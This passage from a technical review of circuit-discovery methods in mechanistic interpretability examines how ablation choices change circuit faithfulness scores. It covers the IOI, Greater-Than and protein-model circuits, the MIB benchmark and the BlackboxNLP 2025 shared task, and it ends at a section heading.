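Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by replacing the heads outside it with means over corrupted prompts. They kept each head in the circuit only at the token positions where they thought it performed its function. In this test, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test.

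| Change to the test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the recipient second, such as "When John and Mary …, John gave" | Higher than for the opposite order |

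Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the test that replaces edges and distinguishes token positions. It best matches Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but its median score was well above 100%.

Replacing edges is a stricter test than replacing nodes, but it gives a higher score on IOI, probably because some of the edges that only the stricter test removes work against the right answer. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the looser test gave the higher accuracy.

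The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores for their circuit, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

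Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise researchers may have chosen the circuit partly because its errors cancel out.

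Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits. One completes docstrings in a four-layer model, and its discoverers had tested it by patching whole nodes. When Miller and colleagues patched edges instead, the circuit performed much better with mean activations than with activations from another prompt. Its discoverers might therefore have trusted it more or less than they did, depending on which of these edge tests they had run.

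The other circuit recalls which sport a player is known for, in the model Pythia-2.8B. Replacing all the model's activations with their means gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. Replacing them with values from a corrupted prompt gave 0%, and the circuit also scored 0% under this replacement. The corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport, so the replacement supplies a wrong answer as well as removing the right one, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to list everything it needs.

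### Seven studies, seven procedures

These differences matter more because researchers have no standard test. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

| Behaviour or method studied | Units | What the researchers replaced | Replacement | Token positions | How they tested the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean value | All | Restored the circuit |
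| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean value | Specific | Restored the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes (paths in the search) | Mean | Specific | Ablated everything else |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted value | All | Ablated everything else |
| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean value | All (specific in the search) | Restored the circuit |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted value | All | Ablated everything else |
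| Players' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted value | Specific | Ablated everything else |

Of the two tests in the last column, ablating everything else is stricter than restoring the circuit. It starts from a clean prompt and corrupts every connection outside the circuit, so information about that prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit starts from a corrupted prompt and puts the circuit's clean activations back. Later parts of the model, including those outside the circuit, then respond to those activations and can help produce the answer.

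Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit by itself, because the ablation partly determines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how it predicts the right one. They also warn that comparing a search method's output with a hand-made circuit can be misleading if the two were found with different ablations.

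The way researchers describe a circuit narrows some choices about how to test it. If they describe it as a list of edges, they should test it by replacing edges, and if they specify token positions, the test should be specific to those positions.

The experiments on trained models show only that a fixed circuit's score changes with the test, which is a narrower claim than the one about Tracr. Miller and colleagues infer that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and perhaps a different algorithm, if they had used another procedure. This is plausible because researchers add and remove edges partly in response to such scores, but testing it would require a new search under each procedure.

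### Circuit size under zero and mean ablation

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* makes such a comparison for nodes. Its algorithm works like ACDC, but removes whole heads and MLPs from GPT-2 small instead of edges, and uses zero or mean ablation.

On one task, GPT-2 small had to supply the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". With zero ablation, the algorithm could shrink the model (excluding embeddings, here and below) by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation and every MLP kept, it shrank the model by 33%, leaving 2 of the 144 attention heads, and accuracy was still 100%. When it could also remove MLPs, it reached a 66% reduction with 3 heads and 6 MLPs, at 83.6% accuracy.

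The 142 heads outside the two-head circuit are probably useful for acronyms too. They still contribute their average vectors, which probably carry information that all the prompts share, such as that a capital letter comes next. A circuit found with zero ablation has to include the heads that supply this information. It may also include some heads only because zeroing them disrupts later layers, so the larger circuit isn't simply a more complete account of the task.

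The circuits the algorithm found with mean ablation also left out many heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. With every MLP kept, the circuits included 57% of the known heads for IOI, 37.5% for Greater-Than and 20% for acronyms. The paper attributes part of this to the replacement value, because a head can matter when researchers patch in its value from another prompt but still be easy to approximate by its mean. Edge B's effect, for example, is twice as large with the corrupted value as with the mean. Other causes are the metric, the order of removal and the very small contributions of some hand-identified heads.

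### The choice of corrupted prompt

Researchers who use counterfactual ablation still have to choose the corrupted prompt. In the Greater-Than task, this prompt usually has a start year ending in 01, which Ferrando and Voita compared with one ending in 00. They used Information Flow Routes to count how often each attention head in GPT-2 small contributed noticeably to the prediction.

When the start year ended in 01, the heads that mattered for the original prompts mattered just as much. Ferrando and Voita find this unsurprising, because the model still has to rule out 00 as an end year. When the start year ended in 00, every two-digit ending was at least as large, and the heads known for the greater-than computation became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile, because its results depend on a template that a person has to choose.

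But this experiment didn't use patching. It shows that the model uses the same heads on both kinds of prompts when the corrupted year ends in 01, but the heads could still carry different information. Edge B is equally large on the clean and corrupted prompts, yet patching it has the biggest effect of the three edges. Hanna and colleagues found a working Greater-Than circuit with the 01 prompts. The comparison is a good reason to try both endings, but it can't show how much the edges would change.

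Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, ran full searches with different corrupted inputs. They studied ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, which are strings of amino acids written as letters. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. The researchers hid one letter in one copy, and the model had to fill it in, which it could do by looking at the other copy. They then corrupted that other copy in four ways:

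- They replaced every amino acid with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution, so that KLRHQ became RIKYE.
- They replaced half of the amino acids with very dissimilar ones.
- They shuffled the segment.
- They hid the whole segment.

All four corruptions substantially reduced the model's accuracy, but they led to circuits of different sizes. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits overall, although replacing half with dissimilar ones gave circuits about as small when the two copies were identical. The smallest circuits were largely contained in the larger ones, particularly for copies with mutations. Circuits found with one corruption stayed about as faithful when the researchers tested them with another. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it describes.

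Among individual MLP neurons, searches with shuffled segments recovered 83% of the important neurons found with similar amino acids. The figure was 73.5% for neurons that respond to biological properties. The main comparison covered whole heads and MLPs, but edge lists could differ more, because two circuits can connect the same nodes differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues gave models a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, which the models should continue with D. For each circuit search, they drew the tokens in both the clean and the corrupted sequences from one frequency band, such as rare words or very common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands shared on average about 37% of their combined edges (a Jaccard index of 0.366).

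This disagreement is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Searches on fresh samples from the same band had an index of only 0.385, so nearly all the disagreement would have appeared without any change of band. Across the five models, the gap between same-band and cross-band comparisons was at most 0.032. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits were also unstable, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repeated searches.

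Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested these band-specific edges by adding one band's edges to those shared by all the circuits and measuring how much accuracy improved on each band. The edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. The small advantage on their own band could mean a little genuine specialisation.

This last conclusion depended on the replacement value. The advantage was statistically significant when the researchers filled in the missing edges with values from the corrupted sequence (resampling). It nearly vanished with zeros, changing sign in two models, and it wasn't significant with means either. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to resampling. The evidence for this isn't conclusive, because zeros pushed accuracy in the larger models close to chance, where a small advantage would be hard to see.

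They also checked that their tests could find specialisation where it exists by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the same procedure found that the circuits differed in both edges and function.

### Different questions or different edge lists

If a new replacement value changes the circuit, the two experiments may be testing different questions about the model, and both circuits can be correct. Alternatively, the search may have found different edges for the same mechanism, in which case the differences reveal little about how the model works.

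In the Tracr model, zero ablation and resampling give different circuits because they test different things. The circuit found with zero ablation has an extra edge that carries the positions, and the known program explains why the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under resampling. In the copying circuits, the difference may come largely from variation between searches, because repeating the search under one condition changed the edges almost as much as changing the condition did.

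A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that the two can occur together. A six-node network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. It outputs 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

The pairs cancel, so the full network always outputs x₂. If the removed nodes are set to 0, node v₁ alone also outputs x₂. Nodes v₂ and v₄ together do the same, because combining x₁ with the difference between x₁ and x₂ gives x₂. These two circuits share no nodes, but both match the full network's output exactly.

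We can tell the two circuits apart if we set the removed nodes to 1 instead. The circuit with only v₁ then has five 1s added to it, which reverses every answer. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ has four, which cancel, so it still works. Setting the removed nodes to 1 therefore rules out the v₁ circuit, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally computes its output.

In trained models, researchers can separate the two interpretations with a few comparisons. If changing the replacement value alters the circuit no more than repeating the search does, the difference is probably noise. If it alters the circuit more, they can test each circuit using the other's replacement value. The protein circuits mostly passed such a test, which favours a shared mechanism. The circuit with only edge B fails under zero ablation because edge A carries something constant that the metric needs.

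Switching between zero and a matched prompt changes which parts of the behaviour the circuit has to explain, so the resulting differences between circuits are often meaningful. Switching between corrupted prompts that remove the same information seems to keep a core set of edges in common, while the others are less stable. But few studies have repeated a full edge search with several replacement values in the same trained model and compared the differences with ordinary variation between runs.

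### Circuits that hold for a range of replacements

One response is to require a circuit to work for many replacement values. Testing more samples can't guarantee this, because an untested value might break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verification, a set of methods for proving that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region.

Let x be a prompt or image under study, and let Z be a continuous region of other inputs. A circuit is robust to patching if

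|output of the circuit on x, with everything else set to its values on z − output of the full model on x| ≤ δ

for every z in Z, where δ is the largest error that the researcher will accept. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. One runs on z and passes its activations to the parts outside the circuit in the other copy, which runs on x. A verifier then computes limits on the difference in outputs for all of Z together. The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the limit.

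They compared this with searches that used zero or mean ablation in small image-classification networks. The table shows the share of ordinary circuits that passed the same test. The proved circuits all pass by construction.

| Images | Robust with zero ablation | Robust with mean ablation | Average size (zero / mean / proved) | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 90 minutes |
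| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Robust circuits were about as small as ordinary ones, so the ordinary searches had mostly kept the wrong components rather than too few. Finding robust circuits takes more computing time than the ordinary searches, which took less than a second. Verification doesn't yet work for the largest models, and the circuits here have at most a few dozen components, each a neuron or an image filter. Nobody could currently run this search on the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

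The proof also covers only values that the network produces on inputs in Z. Suppose the inputs in the three-edge example vary smoothly between the clean and corrupted prompts. Edge A stays at (50, 0), and C always contributes 0 to M. A circuit with only B then gives M = 9 for every allowed replacement and passes with δ = 0. Zeroing A still lowers M by 5, but the proof doesn't cover zero because A never takes that value. The method makes resampling much more rigorous, but researchers still have to decide whether information that never varies is part of the task.

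Hadad and colleagues also prove results about circuit size. A search that removes one component at a time can stop before it finds a smaller working circuit. In the toy network, with removed nodes set to 0, removing any one node from the circuit v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't. This problem can't arise if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues show that this holds when the proof covers a range of inputs as well as replacements, and when the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is hard to meet, because Grant and colleagues showed that mixing real activations usually leads outside their natural range.

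### Scoring without corrupted prompts

Another response is to avoid corrupted prompts when scoring. *Beyond Patching* introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which looks for what stays the same when someone rewords a prompt. It scores attention heads and MLP weight matrices in three steps:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. For each paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task's metric with respect to the model's weights, and average the five gradients. This weakens the parts that depend on wording.
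2. Treat the heads in each layer as one group and the MLP matrices as another. In each group, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of the 100 averaged gradients.
3. Score each head or matrix by how much those directions involve its own weights, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by how consistently the group's gradients point the same way across prompts.

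The paper compared SCA with EAP and two versions of EAP-IG on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. It corrupted the highest-ranked attention heads and measured how quickly performance fell. SCA was close to the EAP methods on most tasks, and better within the first ten heads on four. On three others, including a version of Greater-Than with prices, SCA needed more heads to cause the same drop in performance. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did worse than SCA on all twelve tasks, so the gradients' directions contained useful information that their size did not.

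On IOI, SCA's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as did EAP-IG's. SCA did worse further down the list, with an average precision of 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods. Average precision is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. SCA was good at finding the name movers and S-inhibition heads but ranked many of the earlier heads too low, including those that detect the repeated name.

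The paper tested only GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, where SCA was weaker on several tasks. SCA also doesn't score edges, so it can't yet replace EAP for building the kind of circuit discussed here.

SCA still requires some choices of comparison. Its gradients come from metrics such as the logit difference, so for IOI a researcher has to name a wrong answer, and the choice of paraphrases determines what counts as mere wording. The tests of its rankings also used corrupted prompts, so they can't show whether SCA finds parts of the mechanism that those prompts hide. *Beyond Patching* presents SCA as a complement to counterfactual methods and suggests using SCA's results to choose where to patch.

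## How well the scores find circuits in benchmark tests

To compare scoring methods, researchers have to test them on the same models and prompts, with the same replacement values. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for this purpose.

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The earlier sentence about John and Mary | All four |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 |
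| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder questions of the same kind | Llama-3.1 |

The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark leaves out model-task pairs where the model performs poorly. It also leaves out arithmetic for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, because those models split numbers into single digits.

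Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. For IOI, a third name replaces the repeated one, as "Sally" does in the earlier example. For arithmetic, the two numbers change. For the multiple-choice tasks, either the correct option changes position or the option letters change.

### Two scores from one curve

A method first scores every edge on a set of training prompts. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They put corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit and measure faithfulness, f, at each size. Two scores summarise the results:

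CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, the level at which the circuit matches the full model. A CMD of 0 is best.

CPR suits researchers who want to find the parts of a network that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain the whole behaviour, including the parts that make the right answer less likely. Mueller and colleagues therefore usually build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and those for CMD from the edges with the highest absolute scores. CPR can be well above 1 because faithfulness can also be well above 1.

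If a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to half the edges, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the second half, because the complete model always has f = 1. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Randomly chosen edges get exactly these scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, so a random half of the model's edges recovers practically nothing.

Half of the area that these scores measure comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and very little comes from the small circuits that researchers most want to find. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325. A method whose circuits failed completely up to that size but were perfect from 2% onwards would still have a CMD of only about 0.015. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits as small as the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than.

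### Results on IOI

The first four columns of numbers show CMD on IOI (lower is better). A dash means Mueller and colleagues found the method too slow or memory-intensive to run.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
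| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |

The last column comes from a small model, with six layers and four heads per layer, that Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. Because they know the circuit, they can check a ranking of edges directly against it. The score is the area under the same kind of curve that Syed and colleagues used to compare EAP with ACDC, so 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

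The gradient methods do well on almost every task. EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average on both CPR and CMD. Methods that score whole nodes do much worse, with CMDs of 0.19–0.38 on IOI, because when a node is included, all its outgoing edges count toward the circuit's size.

### Is the test fair to Information Flow Routes?

Information Flow Routes is the only method in the table that uses neither a corrupted prompt nor an intervention. But the test gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. An edge that carries the same vector on the original and corrupted prompts therefore can't improve a circuit's score, however much the model relies on it.

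In the three-edge example, Information Flow Routes ranks edge A first, while EAP ranks edge B first. The table gives the faithfulness of a circuit with only one of these edges.

| Edge kept | Corrupted values outside | Zeros outside |
|---|---|---|
| A (first choice of Information Flow Routes) | 0 | 0.56 |
| B (first choice of EAP) | 1 | 0.44 |

When the edges outside the circuit are given corrupted values, EAP's choice is perfect and the other is useless. When they are set to zero, A is slightly better. MIB therefore shows that Information Flow Routes is poor at finding the edges that distinguish two prompts, a task Ferrando and Voita didn't design it for. MIB can't show how well the method finds everything the model uses.

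This mismatch doesn't explain all the poor results, though. A circuit full of irrelevant edges recovers nothing and gets a CMD of 0.75, which is the method's score on Gemma-2. Its score on Llama-3.1 is worse, at 0.83. Its CPR there was 0.09, and CPR can fall below 0.25 only if faithfulness is negative at some circuit sizes, meaning that keeping the selected edges left the model with a lower logit difference than keeping none.

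The method did much better on arithmetic in Llama-3.1. Its CMD was 0.22, compared with 0.75 for random edges, and its CPR was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for EAP. It also beat random edges on most of the other tasks but was slightly worse on ARC Challenge.

Part of the poor performance may come from how Mueller and colleagues adapted the method. Their version compares a node's whole output with the receiving node's whole input, instead of scoring each head's contribution from each position, so the benchmark results don't fully apply to the original method.

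The model with a known circuit allows a fairer comparison, because grading a ranking against a list of edges requires no replacement values. Information Flow Routes scored 0.71 on this model, the same as EAP-IG with blended inputs. This is encouraging, but it comes from one tiny model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a particular circuit. That model may therefore contain fewer large, irrelevant signals than an ordinary language model.

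### Exact patching does not always win

Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, but it does not always find better circuits. On IOI in GPT-2, it has the lowest CMD and a CPR of 2.30, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, however, its CMD is 0.49, while EAP gets 0.15 and EAP-IG at most 0.02. On multiple choice in the same model, exact patching has a CMD of 0.36 and EAP has 0.07.

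Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, which makes its averages less reliable. It can also miss redundant edges, because it patches each edge alone while the test replaces most of the model's edges at once.

Exact patching's low score on the known circuit, 0.28, is hard to explain by a shortage of prompts. Noise from too few prompts would pull the score towards chance (0.5), but exact patching systematically ranked the circuit's edges below the others. Redundancy could cause this by hiding the effects of edges in the circuit, though that is a guess.

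Considering many edges together doesn't guarantee a better circuit. Uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method for learning which edges to keep, considers many at once throughout its search. It came close to the best methods on IOI, but its CMD on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 was 0.20, much worse than EAP's.

Estimating each edge's separate effect accurately is therefore not enough to produce the best circuit. This fits the earlier finding that more accurate estimates explain only part of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP.

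### Matching the search to the test

Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP with three replacement values. They tested all the resulting circuits with corrupted values, and the table shows the CMDs.

| Model and task | Corrupted values | Means | Optimised constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
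| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.06 | 0.25 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.07 | Not run |

Corrupted values give the best results in every row. Mueller and colleagues expected this because using them makes the search closely resemble the test. They add that corrupted values more precisely isolate the difference between the two prompts, which the metric also measures.

The order reverses on the known circuit, where means scored 0.78, optimised constants 0.77 and corrupted values 0.73. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that at least part of the advantage in the table comes from using the same kind of replacement value in the search and the test. A benchmark that replaced edges with means could well rank the three versions differently.

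The results also only partly test Li and Janson's optimal ablation. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues trained one constant for each node beforehand and used these in EAP, instead of adjusting them while choosing the edges.

Small differences in MIB scores deserve little weight. The benchmark has a public test set and a private one. On the private multiple-choice questions, EAP's CMD in Qwen-2.5 was 0.12 with corrupted values and 0.11 with optimised constants. This reverses the order in the table, which isn't surprising when each test set has only 50 questions. Some scores differ much more between the public and private sets. On ARC Challenge, the CPR of EAP-IG with blended inputs was 0.98 on the public set but 0.31 on the private one, close to the 0.25 for random edges. Its CMD was 0.22 on both.

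### Combining scores and choosing edges by sign

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the private test set.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. They started edge pruning from the EAP-IG scores so that it had less to learn. The table compares this ensemble with Mueller and colleagues' private-test results for older methods.

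| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 IOI | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The ensemble clearly improved on EAP-IG's CPR but not on its CMD. Another entry, by Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, and exact edge patching showed a similar pattern. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best, because the top method depended on the metric. They didn't compare running times, so it is unclear how much extra computation the gains required.

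The third team kept the scores and changed how it chose edges from them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that ranking by absolute value can select too many harmful edges. Suppose four edges contribute +4, −3, +2 and +1 to the metric, for a total of 4 in the full model. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with two or three of these edges, assuming that their contributions add up.

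| Rule | Two edges | Faithfulness | Three edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest absolute scores | +4, −3 | 0.25 | +4, −3, +2 | 0.75 |
| Highest scores | +4, +2 | 1.5 | +4, +2, +1 | 1.75 |
| At least 60% from the highest scores, the rest by absolute score | +4, +2 | 1.5 | +4, +2, −3 | 0.75 |

Selecting edges by highest score gives the circuit with faithfulness closest to 1 when the circuit has two edges, but selecting by highest absolute score does better with three. The mixed rule matches the better choice in both cases. Nikankin and colleagues use this rule for CMD and choose the percentage separately for each model and task.

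They also checked whether the signs were reliable by computing EAP-IG scores on ten resampled sets of prompts. The scores changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. For CPR, they kept only edges whose scores were consistently on one side of a threshold.

Finally, they replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds the best available edge at each step, with an exact optimisation. It finds the set of connected edges with the highest total score for a given circuit size. The table shows results on the public test set.

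| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, optimised with the mixed rule | CPR, greedy | CPR, optimised with stable edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
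| Gemma-2, ARC Easy | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each score improved in four of the six rows, usually by very little. Keeping only stable edges helped CPR more than CMD. On the validation prompts, that step alone raised CPR in all six cases, but it worsened CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.025 to 0.285.

Nikankin and colleagues found that exact optimisation produced much higher total scores than greedy selection, but hardly more faithful circuits. They attribute this to a gap between the estimated scores and the edges' true importance.

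### Newer gradient methods on MIB

GIM and RelP, which change the backward pass of attribution patching, also do well on the benchmark. Edin and colleagues combined GIM with EAP and reported the best performance so far on the public test set for MIB's circuit tests. Their comparison included the ensemble method from the shared task.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests RelP on all five tasks for Llama-3.1. The table shows RelP's CMDs next to those of the older methods.

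| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's average score on MIB equals that of plain EAP, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP does better than EAP on ARC Challenge and worse on multiple choice and ARC Easy. They report only the best of the RelP variants they tried, which gives it a slight advantage. Still, the result shows that RelP can work for edges, despite the concern that freezing the attention weights removes the effects of queries and keys.

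MIB's public leaderboard stayed open to new methods after the shared task. Several methods already have CMD scores between 0.01 and 0.03 on the IOI task, which leaves less room for improvement than on the multiple-choice and ARC tasks. Separating the best methods on IOI would require a score that gives more weight to small circuits.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

These comparisons rely on the assumption that a more faithful circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of exactly the same size, so that a circuit couldn't score higher just by keeping more of the model.

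They used four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, acronyms and docstrings. They also used ten small models with known circuits from InterpBench. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Run EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns a mask over edges, each 30 times per task with different prompts. Cut every circuit to the size of the published or known one, such as 963 edges for IOI.
2. Measure each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, using resampled values, means and zeros in turn. The main score, F, is the KL divergence from the full model's output with its sign reversed, so higher is better.
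3. Measure each circuit's behaviour on 100 other prompts. This score, Q, is the share of answers that match the full model's. For Greater-Than, it is the share of valid end years.
4. Compare every pair of different circuits that the same method found for the same task.

Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

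For example, suppose B matches 98% of the full model's answers and W matches 96%, but B's KL divergence is 0.30 and W's is 0.25. Selecting by faithfulness then gives W. The table shows the pooled results for the pretrained models.

| Replacement in the faithfulness test | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q | Misranked pairs that lost at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 1.39 points | 36 of 959 |
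| Mean | 27.6% | 2.28 points | 136 of 1,467 |
| Zero | 41.2% | 5.55 points | 506 of 2,192 |

Zero ablation was only a little better than chance, since choosing between the circuits at random would misrank half of the pairs, not counting ties. Changing the faithfulness metric didn't prevent misranking. With resampled values, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%.

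Most of the losses under resampling were small, with a median of 0.67 points. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with replacement values from three other prompts, which gives 300 answers for a task with one answer per prompt. A loss of 0.67 points on such a task is a difference of two answers. Many of these pairs are therefore practically tied, and a new set of prompts could easily reverse their order. The losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, since almost a quarter were at least 5 points.

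The misranking rate also depends on how similar the circuits are in quality, so a high rate doesn't mean that a method finds bad circuits. EAP-IG's circuits had the highest rate under resampling, at 24.4%, but choosing the wrong circuit lost only 1.1 points on average. On IOI, its circuits matched an average of 98% of the full model's answers, so they differed little in quality.

Misranking also occurs without any search. Geng and colleagues swapped some edges or heads in the published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. In the four pretrained tasks, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score under resampling in 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits. For Greater-Than, this rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

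### Restoring the original signals

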